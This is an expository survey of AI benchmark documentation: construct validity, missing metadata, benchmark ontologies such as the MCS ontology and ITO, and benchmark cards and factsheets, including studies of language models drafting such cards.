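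In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the reference. A model could reason well and still fail because of an arithmetic error. The GSM8K paper addressed this by giving its model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest changing the benchmark itself, so that models answer with a mathematical expression and the scorer evaluates it.

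Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to test. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. The share of all benchmarks with a widely accepted definition is therefore:

0.782 × 0.522 ≈ 0.41

Besides a definition of the phenomenon, construct validity requires evidence that the task measures it and little else. Researchers can check whether the items cover all the important parts of the ability, whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability but not with tests of different abilities, and whether scores predict performance in real use. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that test similar phenomena, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

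An Australian version of CycIC's question about Rob could provide such evidence. In this version, Rob goes to the graveyard in summer and the park in winter, so on July 27 he will be at the park. A model that merely associates July with summer will answer "graveyard". If models did equally well on the American and Australian versions, the label "temporal reasoning" would be easier to defend.

The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.524). It also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

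Benchmark makers also tend to leave out whose needs the scores are meant to represent. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, checked the documentation of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. The documentation for all 16 included where the content came from, but none of it included whose needs the scores represent. For instance, the makers of a medical benchmark built from licensing exams may name the exams but not the healthcare settings where the scores apply.

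Unstated assumptions about users can affect scores. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to DROP, a reading test, and changed only their spelling, date format or time format. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was small, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 36 to 92 percentage points. Benchmark users could anticipate this if the documentation listed which spellings and formats the scorer accepts.

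### Why the information is missing

The best-supported explanation for missing metadata is that researchers describe benchmarks in prose and never convert it into searchable fields. This fits the 64% coverage in *CroissantMiner* and the lack of standardized metadata in *BetterBench*. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) classified benchmarks from their papers because almost all makers publish a paper, but many don't release code or task files. It found no paper for 39 benchmarks and used web pages, blog posts, technical reports or repositories instead.

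Converting prose into fields takes judgement, since the relevant facts may be spread across a paper. When Arda and colleagues had people check the extracted information, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.96 on whether a dataset is continually updated but only 0.45 on how its makers analysed their annotations. Language models also made their largest errors on long answers that drew on several parts of a paper. Conversion can't recover information missing from the paper, such as the cost of running the eight agent benchmarks.

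Labelling individual items takes a lot of expert time, which helps explain why so few benchmarks have such labels. Xu and colleagues' two annotators needed about eight weeks to label the topics in one benchmark. Even checking a language model's work on 102 papers took 22 volunteers, who made 9,595 ratings. The number of new datasets adds to the work, since Hugging Face users created more than 32,000 a month in 2025. But the effort required does little to explain why run settings are missing, because the harness already has the temperature and could save it automatically.

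Language models have made labelling benchmarks much less work. *Harder Than the Task* used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify every benchmark, working from its paper if it had one. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sort all 635 benchmarks into subject categories by name alone. It put JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade answers, under law, and PathMCQA, a set of pathology questions, under commonsense reasoning. The researchers corrected these and 15 other entries, so the labelling still needed people who knew the benchmarks.

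Authors may also have little to gain from better records. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies and list misaligned incentives among the systemic flaws of benchmarking. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that authors leave out costs because reporting them would make results look expensive, but they call this speculation. The evidence for this explanation is thin because none of these researchers compared authors who faced different incentives.

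Some evidence supports a simpler explanation, that nobody asked the authors for the information. Whenever Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave a paper 0 on a field, it was for missing information rather than a false statement. Only the paper on MBPP, a programming benchmark, got full marks for cost. It reported the computing power and carbon emissions of training, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute this to reporting customs in its subfield. In *BetterBench*, Reuel and colleagues likewise assume that makers of poor benchmarks don't know what a good one needs.

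If authors leave out information merely because nobody requires it, requiring it should help. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made Croissant metadata on responsible AI compulsory for all dataset submissions in 2026. Researchers could compare submissions from before and after the rule to see how much more information authors provided once they had to.

Disagreement over terms is a separate obstacle, even for fields that seem simple. The people checking *CroissantMiner*'s data agreed slightly less often than chance on a dataset's publisher (−0.09). Some took the publisher to be the site that hosts the data, others the conference or journal, and others the authors' institution. A clearer definition could fix this, but "reasoning" is harder to settle. Boratko and colleagues' labellers worked from written definitions of each reasoning type and still agreed only slightly more often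 than chance. Disagreement over terms can therefore explain why reasoning types are missing or inconsistent, but it can't explain why temperatures are missing or inconsistent too.

Finally, a complete description of a benchmark can become outdated. This was part of the difficulty with the two SWE-bench Verified reports. They used different agent software, and the maintainers of the official version had since changed its version tag, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi couldn't easily tell which version was meant. Companies also update models without changing their names, so a score without a date may belong to an older model.

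The test environment can change in the same way. Developers often distribute it as a Docker image, a package containing the software that a task needs. A tag such as "latest" can point to different images over time. A digest is a code computed from the image's contents, so it always identifies the same image. None of the eight agent benchmarks gave a digest.

Papers and repositories also diverge. The repositories for MLE-bench and OSWorld gave more detail than the papers about the environment and how to run the tests, while Mind2Web's paper gave more detail about methods. Makers can limit the confusion by numbering their releases, as AgentBench's did with versions 0.1 and 0.2, and by announcing when they stop maintaining a benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for this announcement, which developers must fill in themselves, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

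## A formal vocabulary for commonsense benchmarks, and a graph of AI tasks

One way to make benchmark descriptions searchable is to define a formal vocabulary and convert existing benchmarks to it. Two projects tried this at very different scales. Santos and colleagues introduced the Machine Common Sense (MCS) Benchmark Ontology in December 2020. It is based on a survey of seven benchmarks and describes individual questions. The Intelligence Task Ontology (ITO), released in 2021, covers more than 3,600 benchmark datasets but doesn't describe their questions.

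### Seven benchmarks with different parts

DARPA's Machine Common Sense program aimed to build a general service that could solve many kinds of commonsense problem. It promoted new benchmarks and adopted difficult ones from outside the program. To keep track of them, the program sorted both benchmarks and question-answering systems by "evaluation dimensions", including question type, topic and reasoning type. DARPA wanted to know which aspects of common sense the existing work covered, and to use this to choose future tasks.

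Little of the necessary information was in a usable form. The Allen Institute for AI hosted many commonsense benchmarks on its leaderboard site, but it stored each one as its makers had released it, with a description in prose. Santos and colleagues began with the seven benchmarks that DARPA had adopted for the program's first year and listed the parts of each:

| Benchmark | What the model reads | What it chooses between | Reasoning labels on items |
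|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | A question | Answers | No |
| CycIC | A question, sometimes with a blank to fill | Answers, or true and false | Yes |
| Cosmos QA | A context and a question | Answers | No |
| Social IQa | A context and a question | Answers | No |
| HellaSwag | The start of a scene | Endings | No |
| aNLI | Observations | Hypotheses that might explain them | No |
| Physical IQa | A goal | Ways to achieve it | No |

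These differences make it harder to use several benchmarks at once. A program written for CommonsenseQA looks for a question, but HellaSwag has none. Programs can also misread answer keys. CycIC's data, as Hugging Face displays it, numbers the five options from 0 to 4, so a key of 3 means the fourth option. A program that counted from 1 would mark the third option as correct.

### One question as a linked-data record

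The ontology replaces the seven layouts with a few general classes. Each item is a BenchmarkSample. Anything the model reads, such as a question, a scene or a goal, is a BenchmarkInput, and an item can have several. Each possible answer is a BenchmarkChoice, whether the original benchmark presents it as an ending, a hypothesis or a solution. The correctChoice property links the item to the right answer, and further classes distinguish the training, development and test splits. Santos and colleagues based the vocabulary on Schema.org, which websites use to describe their content to search engines.

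They also wrote a converter that turns a benchmark's files into linked data. Linked data consists of short statements, each of which connects two things through a named property. (Croissant uses linked data as well.) Their published example is an item from Social IQa, in which Skylar comes back early in the evening after partying for a night and a day. The model must choose a description of Skylar from "a party girl", "very shy" and "exhausted". These are some of the statements in the record:

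| Subject | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa-37 | type | BenchmarkSample |
| SocialIQa-37 | includedInDataset | SocialIQa/train |
| SocialIQa-37 | input | SocialIQa-37-input-1 |
| SocialIQa-37-input-1 | type | BenchmarkQuestion |
| SocialIQa-37-input-1 | text | How would you describe Skylar? |
| SocialIQa-37 | choice | SocialIQa-37-choice-1 |
| SocialIQa-37-choice-1 | text | a party girl |
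| SocialIQa-37 | correctChoice | SocialIQa-37-choice-1 |

The key identifies the correct choice by name instead of by position, so it no longer matters whether counting starts at 0 or 1.

The converter writes these statements in JSON-LD, which extends JSON, a plain-text format that programs commonly use to exchange data. According to W3C, the web's standards body, every JSON-LD file is also a valid JSON file, and a developer who knows JSON needs only two extra keywords for basic use. One keyword gives a thing its identifier, and the other points to a context, which defines the field names. Santos and colleagues put the technical definitions in a separate context file, which keeps the records short enough for a person to read.

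Converting a benchmark to the new format doesn't improve its content. The Skylar item, for example, keeps the reference answer "a party girl", though "exhausted" seems at least as good a description of someone who has partied for a night and a day.

### Searching across benchmarks

Users search the records with SPARQL, a query language for linked data. A SPARQL query is a list of statements with some values left blank, each blank marked with a question mark. The database returns every way of filling in the blanks that makes all the statements true.

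Santos and colleagues give two example queries. The first lists the training items of a chosen benchmark, with the text and type of each input. The second searches all benchmarks for items of type LogicalReasoning that contain a question. In one CycIC item of this type, a couple out walking see either a mountain beaver or a ring. What they saw was not a mammal, so it must have been the ring.

A similar query can find the benchmarks that test temporal reasoning. The query below counts the relevant items in each split. It assumes there is a class named TemporalReasoning, by analogy with LogicalReasoning.

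```
SELECT ?split (COUNT(DISTINCT ?item) AS ?total) WHERE {
  ?item mcs:includedInDataset ?split .
  ?item mcs:input ?part .
  ?part rdf:type/rdfs:subClassOf* mcs:TemporalReasoning .
}
GROUP BY ?split
```

The first line inside the braces finds each item and the split it belongs to, and the second finds the parts that the model reads. The third keeps an item only if one of those parts has the type "temporal reasoning" or any narrower type, which could include "temporal sequences". The last line counts the items in each split.

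For CycIC, the count would include the Rob question and others closely resembling it. In one of these, Charity visits a campground every day in summer and a graveyard every day in winter, and the model must identify where Charity will go on August 3. Hugging Face displays this question with the same two labels as the Rob question.

### What the searches miss

The query would return nothing for the other six benchmarks, because only CycIC's items came labelled by reasoning type. The converter changes a benchmark's layout, and Santos and colleagues describe no step that adds labels. Their record for the Skylar item has no reasoning type or topic, although a labeller could reasonably have marked the item as temporal, since the solver may need to work out how long Skylar has been partying.

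A user could easily misread the results, because SPARQL omits the six benchmarks instead of listing them with a count of zero. It would also omit a fully labelled benchmark that had no items about time. Before drawing conclusions about gaps, a user would have to count the items in each benchmark that have any reasoning label, and treat unlabelled items as unknown.

Another problem with the logical-reasoning query is that it accepts only items that contain a question. Items in aNLI, HellaSwag and Physical IQa contain observations, scenes or goals instead, so the query would miss all three benchmarks even if someone labelled every item in them. The temporal query above avoids this problem because it accepts any kind of input.

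Santos and colleagues' evaluation consists of the two queries and a screenshot of a prototype browsing tool with three labelled CycIC questions. They don't report how many items either query returned or how many benchmarks those items came from, and they ran no user study. The paper shows that one format can hold benchmarks with very different layouts, which is useful to programmers but much less useful to someone who wants to compare benchmarks by reasoning type.

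### Labels from the start

Santos and colleagues published the ontology openly and hoped others would adopt and extend it. They planned to add open-ended benchmarks and information about how systems reach their answers, such as the chain of facts a system followed through a knowledge base.

*A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense* (Santos, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the group's next benchmark, TG-CSR, which dealt with the missing labels more directly by assigning every question to a category from the outset. The group now criticised even CycIC's labels, because the categories lacked clear definitions and CycIC's makers had not specified how they used them when creating the questions. They also argued that to learn what Social IQa contains, a user had to guess from its description or read thousands of questions.

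TG-CSR's categories come from a theory by Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, who collected the concepts that people use in planning and grouped them into 48 areas. Santos and colleagues used nine: time, space, physical entities, values and quantities, activities, goals, scheduling, world states and emotions. They chose the first eight because annotators in an earlier experiment had agreed relatively well on them. Annotators had found sentences about emotions hard to classify, but Santos and colleagues included emotions so that the benchmark would cover at least one psychological or social aspect of common sense.

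The authors still argued about which categories questions belonged in, especially questions about time, activities and scheduling. For example, the answer to a question about when to do something could be "10:00 AM", which is a time, or "after eating breakfast", which refers to an activity. They decided that the type of answer determines the category. One question asks how a traveller called Chloe felt after dropping the French destinations from a trip. All ten options are feelings or similar states, so the category is "emotions".

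The rule is easy to apply, but it classifies answers rather than reasoning. All the options for the Rob question are places, so the rule would probably put that question under "space", much as sorting by question word does.

Writing questions to fit categories also takes effort. The first release of TG-CSR had 331 question-answer pairs, all about planning a holiday abroad, whereas CycIC has thousands of items. The group distributed TG-CSR as ordinary JSON files for a competition website. Santos, He and colleagues later published it in a journal, in *A Theoretically Grounded Question Answering Data Set for Evaluating Machine Common Sense* (2024).

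### A graph of results from the whole field

A team at the Medical University of Vienna built ITO for a different purpose, to study AI research as a whole: which tasks researchers test, how they measure success and how quickly scores improve. The graph therefore describes published results. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) counts 26,495 results on 3,633 benchmark datasets, drawn from 7,649 papers published between 2000 and August 2021.

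A typical entry records the score of the language model DeBERTa-1.5B on Words in Context, a dataset that tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. ITO links the score to the model, the dataset, the metric and the task, in this case "word sense disambiguation". The tasks form a hierarchy of 1,100 classes under 16 broad headings such as language, vision and audio. A task can have more than one parent. Answering questions about images, for instance, belongs under both language and vision, so a search for either will find it.

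Nearly all of the data came from Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and ranked models on leaderboards. The site extracted some results from papers automatically, and volunteers added others. A script converted the data into linked data, and two of ITO's authors spent several months reorganising it.

Volunteers had entered more than 800 metric names, with over 60 variants for some metrics. The curators chose one standard name for each metric, usually the title of its Wikipedia article if there was a suitable one, and mapped the variants to it. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) used the graph in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* and found 87 metrics for which some benchmarks seemed to treat higher scores as better and others lower scores. They resolved these cases by hand.

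Blagec and colleagues checked the graph with software that looks for contradictions and common design mistakes. They also used its vocabulary to describe more than 450 medical datasets and benchmarks, and found that it had every concept they needed. These checks show that the vocabulary is consistent and broad, but not that each benchmark is under the right task. That depends on the judgement of the two curators, and Blagec and colleagues don't report how often they agreed. The 16 broad headings are based on those of Papers with Code, because the team found no classification with a better foundation.

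### What the graph made it possible to study

Ott and colleagues used ITO to trace 3,765 benchmarks in language and vision. About half (1,935) had results from at least three different dates, so many benchmarks had apparently seen little use after their release. To compare progress across different metrics, Ott and colleagues expressed each new record as a share of the benchmark's total improvement so far:

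r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first result)

Suppose a benchmark's first result was 60%, the next record was 75% and the latest is 90%. The step from 60% to 75% gets a value of 15/30, or 0.5.

They also grouped the record-score histories by shape, using only those with at least five records over at least a year. That left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the total. Of these, 460 grew fairly continuously, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a time and then jumped.

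Scores in the second group may level off because models have reached the highest score the benchmark allows, or because researchers have stopped making progress or lost interest. Telling these apart requires knowing the highest achievable score, which can be below 100% if some reference answers are wrong. Ott and colleagues say that it would be best to examine every benchmark by hand, but that the data to do so don't exist for the vast majority.

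The graph also has gaps because Papers with Code did. Ott and colleagues estimated their size from 20 randomly chosen datasets, which 7,595 papers had introduced or cited. They read a random sample of 365 citing papers and found that 14 of them, or 3.84%, reported a new record:

0.0384 × 7,595 ≈ 291 papers with records

95 / 291 ≈ 0.33

Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, about a third of the expected number. The estimate depends on only 14 papers, so the true share could be from about 20% to 54%. Ott and colleagues consider this enough to study broad trends. For a single benchmark, though, a flat stretch could mean that nobody had entered the latest results.

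### The end of Papers with Code

ITO's makers promised to import new data periodically and designed the graph for this. Their script places unfamiliar tasks and metrics in a holding class until a curator sorts them. Ott and colleagues used an export from July 30, 2022 for their analysis.

In the same paper, they advised benchmark makers to set up leaderboards on Papers with Code. The site shut down in July 2025, less than three years later. Coursera, an online course provider, notes that the site's data are still publicly available. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, the live leaderboards and the interface that let programs fetch results are gone, and the owner, Meta, sent visitors to Hugging Face. CodeSOTA offers its own leaderboards as a replacement, so it has an interest in stressing the loss.

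Researchers can still use the archive to study the years before the closure, but ITO's import script no longer has a source of new results. To extend the graph, researchers would have to find another source and match its task and metric names to those already in the graph.

One attempt at a revival uses AI agents to read papers and generate leaderboards automatically, as Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, described in June 2026. This could remove the need for thousands of volunteers. But at the time, one person was checking all the results, and the agents had processed only prominent papers already known to hold records. A collection built this way would be of limited use for finding neglected benchmarks, which made up a large part of Ott and colleagues' data.

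### Depth and breadth

The two ontologies can answer almost opposite questions:

| | MCS Benchmark Ontology | Intelligence Task Ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | One item | One result |
| Scale | Designed around 7 benchmarks | 3,633 benchmark datasets |
| Source of labels | Benchmark makers | Papers with Code and two curators |
| Can find | The wording, options and answer of the Rob question | The record scores on a benchmark over time |
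| Can't find | How well any model did | Which items involve time |

Much of this division is due to the labour that labelling requires. Xu and colleagues' two annotators spent about eight weeks on ARC. At that rate, labelling all the datasets in ITO by topic would take more than 550 years. The true figure would be lower, since many datasets are smaller than ARC and language models can now help.

ITO's curators kept the work manageable by labelling each benchmark as a whole. As a result, a task class such as "question answering" covers every item in a benchmark like CycIC, from missed phone calls to car inspections. The MCS ontology can separate these items, but only where someone has already labelled them.

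Two linked-data graphs are fairly easy to join if both use the same identifier for a benchmark. A user could then start from a benchmark's scores in ITO and look up its items in the MCS ontology. The joined graphs still couldn't show how well models handle questions about time, because ITO stores scores for whole benchmarks or splits. To show that, evaluators would have to publish each model's score on each item, under the same identifiers as the item labels.

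## Benchmark cards and questionnaires, and who fills them in

Ontologies suit people who can write database queries. Someone who only wants to know whether a bias test fits their product needs a document they can read in a few minutes, such as a benchmark card. Questionnaires produce much the same document from answers to fixed questions. Cards and questionnaires are both simpler than an ontology, but their usefulness depends more on the author's wording.

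### Earlier documents for datasets and models

Both formats grew out of documentation for datasets and models. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, gives dataset creators questions in seven sections, which roughly match the stages of creating, maintaining and distributing a dataset. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which summarise what a trained model is for, how its developers tested it, how well it performed and where it falls short.

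*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) argues that datasheets and model cards leave a gap. A datasheet covers where the data came from, but not how evaluators use it to test a model. A model card includes scores, but has no structured way to record how evaluators obtained them. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same gap, and each paper introduces a document for the benchmark itself.

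### The fields of a BenchmarkCard

Sokol and colleagues' template has 30 fields in six sections:

| Section | Fields |
|---|---|
| Benchmark details | Name, overview, data type, domains, languages, similar benchmarks, resources |
| Purpose and users | Goal, audience, tasks, limitations, out-of-scope uses |
| Data | Source, size, format, annotation |
| Methodology | Methods, metrics, calculation, interpretation, baseline results, validation |
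| Targeted risks | Risk categories, AI Risk Atlas entry, demographic analysis, potential harm |
| Ethics and law | Privacy, data licence, consent, compliance with regulations |

Authors can skip fields that don't apply, so a card for a mathematics benchmark might list no targeted risks. Sokol and colleagues distribute the cards as formatted text for people and as JSON for programs. But authors fill most fields with free text, so a program can do little more than search them for matching words.

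The exception is meant to be the field for the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's published list of AI risks. A shared list makes it possible to compare what benchmarks cover, and Sokol and colleagues have mapped more than 130 benchmarks to lists of this kind. But the entries in their two sample cards, such as "Social bias and fairness concerns in AI systems", read more like summaries than labels.

### Meta's 27 questions

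Bordes and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined hundreds of evaluations in areas such as vision, language and speech, and sorted their characteristics into five dimensions. "Alignment", the last of these, has a special meaning here: it covers whether a test is reliable, valid and robust. The online form, Meta's *Eval Factsheet*, divides 27 questions among the five:

| Dimension | Questions | What they cover |
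|---|---|---|
| Context | 6 | Name, description, makers, code, paper, date |
| Scope | 5 | Purpose, capabilities, general properties, types of input and output |
| Structure | 5 | Source of the inputs, source of the reference answers, size, splits, whether the items change |
| Method | 5 | Who or what judges the answers, procedure, access to the model, whether there is a private test set, details of that set |
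| Alignment | 6 | Validation, score on a validity checklist, baselines, robustness checks, weaknesses, related benchmarks |

Some of the form's questions are mandatory and others only recommended. The form has many more fields with fixed options than a BenchmarkCard. An author picks from lists to give the benchmark's purpose (development, selection, deployment or research) and its general properties, such as fairness, safety or efficiency. The validity checklist comes from Bean and colleagues' review.

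### One benchmark in both formats

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. An item might mention a young man and an old man and ask which of them is bad with computers. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue, so the correct answer is "unknown". In the disambiguated version, an extra sentence supplies the answer, and the model should give that answer even if it goes against the stereotype.

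BBQ is one of Sokol and colleagues' two sample cards. It is not among Bordes and colleagues' examples, but the card contains enough information to answer many of Meta's questions. The right-hand column below does this for the fields that matter most to somebody choosing a test:

| Information | BenchmarkCard | Eval Factsheet |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Social biases in question-answering models | Property, from a list: fairness. Capability, in free text: perhaps "answering without stereotypes" |
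| Task | Questions with ambiguous and disambiguated contexts | Text in, text out |
| Source | Hand-crafted templates | New dataset |
| Size | 58,492 examples | Medium (1,000 to 100,000) |
| Scoring | Accuracy and two bias scores | Automatic, against reference answers |
| Validation | Human evaluation by crowdworkers | The same, plus a checklist score that the card cannot supply |
| Private test set | No field | Unknown from the card |
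| Limitations | Only some kinds of bias; US English | The same |

The factsheet would be easier to sort and filter, because "fairness" and "medium" come from fixed lists. The card better explains what a model has to do, whereas "text in, text out" would fit almost any language benchmark.

Some of the card's entries don't follow the template. "Domains" should hold subject areas, but BBQ's entry, "Social Bias, Fairness, QA", also includes a question format, QA. "Calculation" should hold precise formulas, but the card names two bias scores and gives only one formula, the percentage of answers other than "unknown" that match the stereotype. A reader would need BBQ's paper to learn how the two scores differ.

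Bordes and colleagues' own examples have similar problems, and fixed options don't prevent them:

- ImageNet, the image benchmark, has a stated size of 14 million images, but the splits on its sheet add up to only 1.35 million. The smaller figures belong to the annual ImageNet competition, which the sheet lists separately as a similar benchmark.
- HumanEval, a programming test, has no entry for size. The number of problems, 164, appears under known limitations, where a program looking for the size would not find it.
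- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, but its sheet classes it as a "continuous arena with periodic updates". That seems to describe Chatbot Arena, another "similar benchmark".

The ImageNet and MT-Bench examples each appear to mix facts about two related benchmarks. The form has a field for a benchmark's name but not its version. A version field might have made these mistakes easier to notice.

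### One word for different skills

Neither template has a field for reasoning type or an agreed list of capabilities. The closest field on a BenchmarkCard is "tasks". The instruction for the capabilities field on Meta's form is only to name the specific capabilities that the evaluation targets. Bordes and colleagues themselves warn that two benchmarks presented as measures of "reasoning capability" may measure it in incompatible ways. If an author writes only "reasoning" in this field, readers can't tell whether the benchmark is compatible with others described the same way.

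Benchmark makers could reasonably enter "temporal reasoning" for both CycIC and a test consisting entirely of clock arithmetic. Somebody comparing the two documents might then treat the tests as interchangeable, even though the Rob question and clock arithmetic require different knowledge.

A card can just as easily omit a capability that the benchmark tests. Reasoning is one of MT-Bench's eight question categories, but Bordes and colleagues list its capabilities as conversational coherence, instruction following and keeping track of context. The word "reasoning" appears only in the field for splits, so searching the capabilities field for it would miss MT-Bench.

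A drop-down menu of reasoning types would get people to use the same terms, but they might still mean different things by them, as the low agreement among Boratko and colleagues' labellers suggests. A card also describes a benchmark as a whole, so it couldn't show how many of CycIC's items are about seasons.

An easier improvement would be to put a sample item next to each capability. The Rob question beside "temporal reasoning" would show readers at once that the test involves more than clock arithmetic. A sample item was one of the most common requests in Sokol and colleagues' user interviews.

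### What users and authors thought of the cards

Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small language model, draft cards for 100 benchmarks from the papers that introduced them. They told the model to include only what a paper stated and to write "N/A" where it gave no information. They then showed cards to people who use benchmarks and people who had made them.

The ten users were six PhD students, two postdoctoral researchers, a designer and a technical-sales engineer. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, each described how they choose benchmarks and then reviewed a sample card. Most said cards like this would help them. One said few cards on Hugging Face had so much detail. Participants looked for different things, including the licence, the dataset size and the annotators' expertise. One said they would not trust annotators from outside chemistry to label a chemistry dataset.

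More than half of the participants suggested adding sample inputs and outputs, as well as explicit comparisons with similar benchmarks. The template has a field for similar benchmarks, but the sample cards list only their names.

Ten interviews are enough to discover common problems but not rare ones. If half of all users missed a certain feature, and the participants were a random sample, the chance that at least one of the ten would mention it is:

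1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999

If only one user in ten missed it, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The request for examples therefore probably reflects a real need, at least among researchers. Eight of the ten participants were academics, so the sample provides little evidence about what people such as regulators need.

The praise is weaker evidence than the requests. According to the published script, before asking participants what difficulties they had faced, the interviewer told them that benchmark documentation is often inconsistent, that choosing a benchmark can be hard, and that the team's cards should help. Participants also knew they were talking to one of the cards' designers, which may have made them more polite.

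Sokol and colleagues emailed benchmark authors to ask whether the drafts were accurate, and received 25 replies. Ten authors said everything was correct or needed only minor clarification, such as a new website link. Others corrected dataset sizes, descriptions of methods, data sources, or statements about whether people or models did the annotation. Some thought the risks GPT-4o mini had listed did not apply to their benchmark. Almost all who replied welcomed the project.

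Sokol and colleagues conclude that authors "largely confirmed the generated cards' accuracy", but 10 of 25 replies is only 40%. They don't break down the other 15, so some of those authors may have asked for additions rather than corrected errors. The replies are also a poor guide to the remaining drafts. If each reply was about a different card and the cards in those 15 replies needed more than minor changes, anywhere from 10 to 85 of the 100 drafts could have met the standard.

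Neither study measured whether people chose better benchmarks after reading a card, and Bordes and colleagues tested their format only on the three examples. In an example from Sokol and colleagues, a social media company that wants to reduce offensive output should pick RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often models produce toxic text, while a researcher checking a question-answering system for bias should pick BBQ. Researchers could test whether cards help by describing needs like these to a group of users, giving half of them cards and the other half the original papers, and comparing their choices and the time they took.

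### Drafting and checking cards automatically

In *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2026), Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues describe a program that drafts a BenchmarkCard and checks each statement in it. They argue that writing cards by hand takes too much time and that authors leave things out, as the history of model cards shows. They cite a study that found that only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those mentions were identical.

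The program works in three phases. In the extraction phase, the user enters the name of a benchmark. The program looks it up in Unitxt, a library of benchmark specifications, and finds the addresses of the benchmark's Hugging Face page and paper. It then collects the information on the page and converts the paper to plain text.

In the composition phase, a language model fills in the card from this material. A separate tool flags likely risks from a structured list and adds them to the card.

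In the validation phase, a language model splits the card into short statements that are each either true or false. For each statement, the program searches the collected material for relevant passages, and a language model ranks what it finds. A tool called FactReasoner then estimates how well the passages support the statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here is how the scale would apply to some possible statements about BBQ:

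| Statement on the card | What the sources contain | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ has 58,492 examples | The same number | Close to 1 |
| BBQ has 100,000 examples | A different number | Close to 0 |
| Banks often use BBQ | Nothing on the subject | About 0.5 |

If a statement scores low, a language model rewrites that part of the card using only the relevant passages, or a person corrects it. Hofmann and colleagues don't say what counts as a low score, how many errors the validation phase catches, or how many the finished cards contain.

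A high score means that the sources support a statement, but the statement may still be false. If a benchmark's paper gives the wrong number of items, the card will repeat the error and pass the check.

A more serious weakness, which Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge, is that a card can be accurate and still omit the main point. In their example, a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish, but some questions deal with Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass. CycIC could have the same problem, since the "multiple choice" tag on its Hugging Face page would support a card that left out its true/false items. Hofmann and colleagues suggest adding a separate completeness check.

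### How much automatic drafts omit or get wrong

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, measured omissions, although for model cards and dataset cards rather than benchmark cards. They collected 2,541 cases, each consisting of a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. They used all three sources to build a reference card, then had ten language models write the card from the paper alone. Completeness is the share of the reference card's fields that a model also filled in:

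completeness = fields filled in on both cards / fields filled in on the reference card

Three other language models rated the quality of the text from 1 to 5 on a sample of 500 cases. The results for four of the ten models show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

| Model | Completeness, model cards | Completeness, dataset cards | Quality, model cards | Quality, dataset cards |
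|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 79% | 70% | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73% | 46% | 3.94 | 3.72 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 22% | 56% | 4.28 | 4.06 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18% | 44% | 4.00 | 3.76 |

Even the best model, Qwen3-30B, omitted 21% of the fields on model cards and 30% on dataset cards, which are more similar to benchmark cards. GPT-5-Mini omitted 78% of the fields on model cards, but the judges rated its text second-highest of the ten models. A reader who judged its cards by the quality of the writing would have had no reason to suspect that so much was missing.

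The models did best on fields that papers usually cover explicitly. Averaged across all ten, completeness was above 70% for basic details and performance, but below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance, the parts of a card that warn users about problems.

The figures depend on the reference cards, which three small language models drafted and two larger ones edited. Two human annotators who checked 100 cases preferred the edited cards to an unedited draft, but their ratings agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.44). Qwen3-30B may also have had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues had used it to pick out the passages for the reference cards, and it would tend to pick the same passages again.

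Zhang and colleagues blame the omissions on the models' difficulty in finding details scattered through long documents. In support, they gave Qwen3-30B all three sources for 100 cards and found that the human ratings barely changed. But those ratings concern the quality of the text on a card, while completeness counts the fields it lacks. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that some of the missing information wasn't in the paper.

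A field can also be present but wrong. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 popular models on Hugging Face and checked the facts. Of these cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. Most errors were speculation or claims that didn't match the cited source. Each documented model's paper was by far the most useful input, while technical files such as configurations added little.

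About half the cards had one wrong section, and a user can't tell which ones, so somebody has to check them all. Toma and colleagues chose models with long, detailed cards, and those models probably also have better papers than most. Obscure models and benchmarks are likely to be harder.

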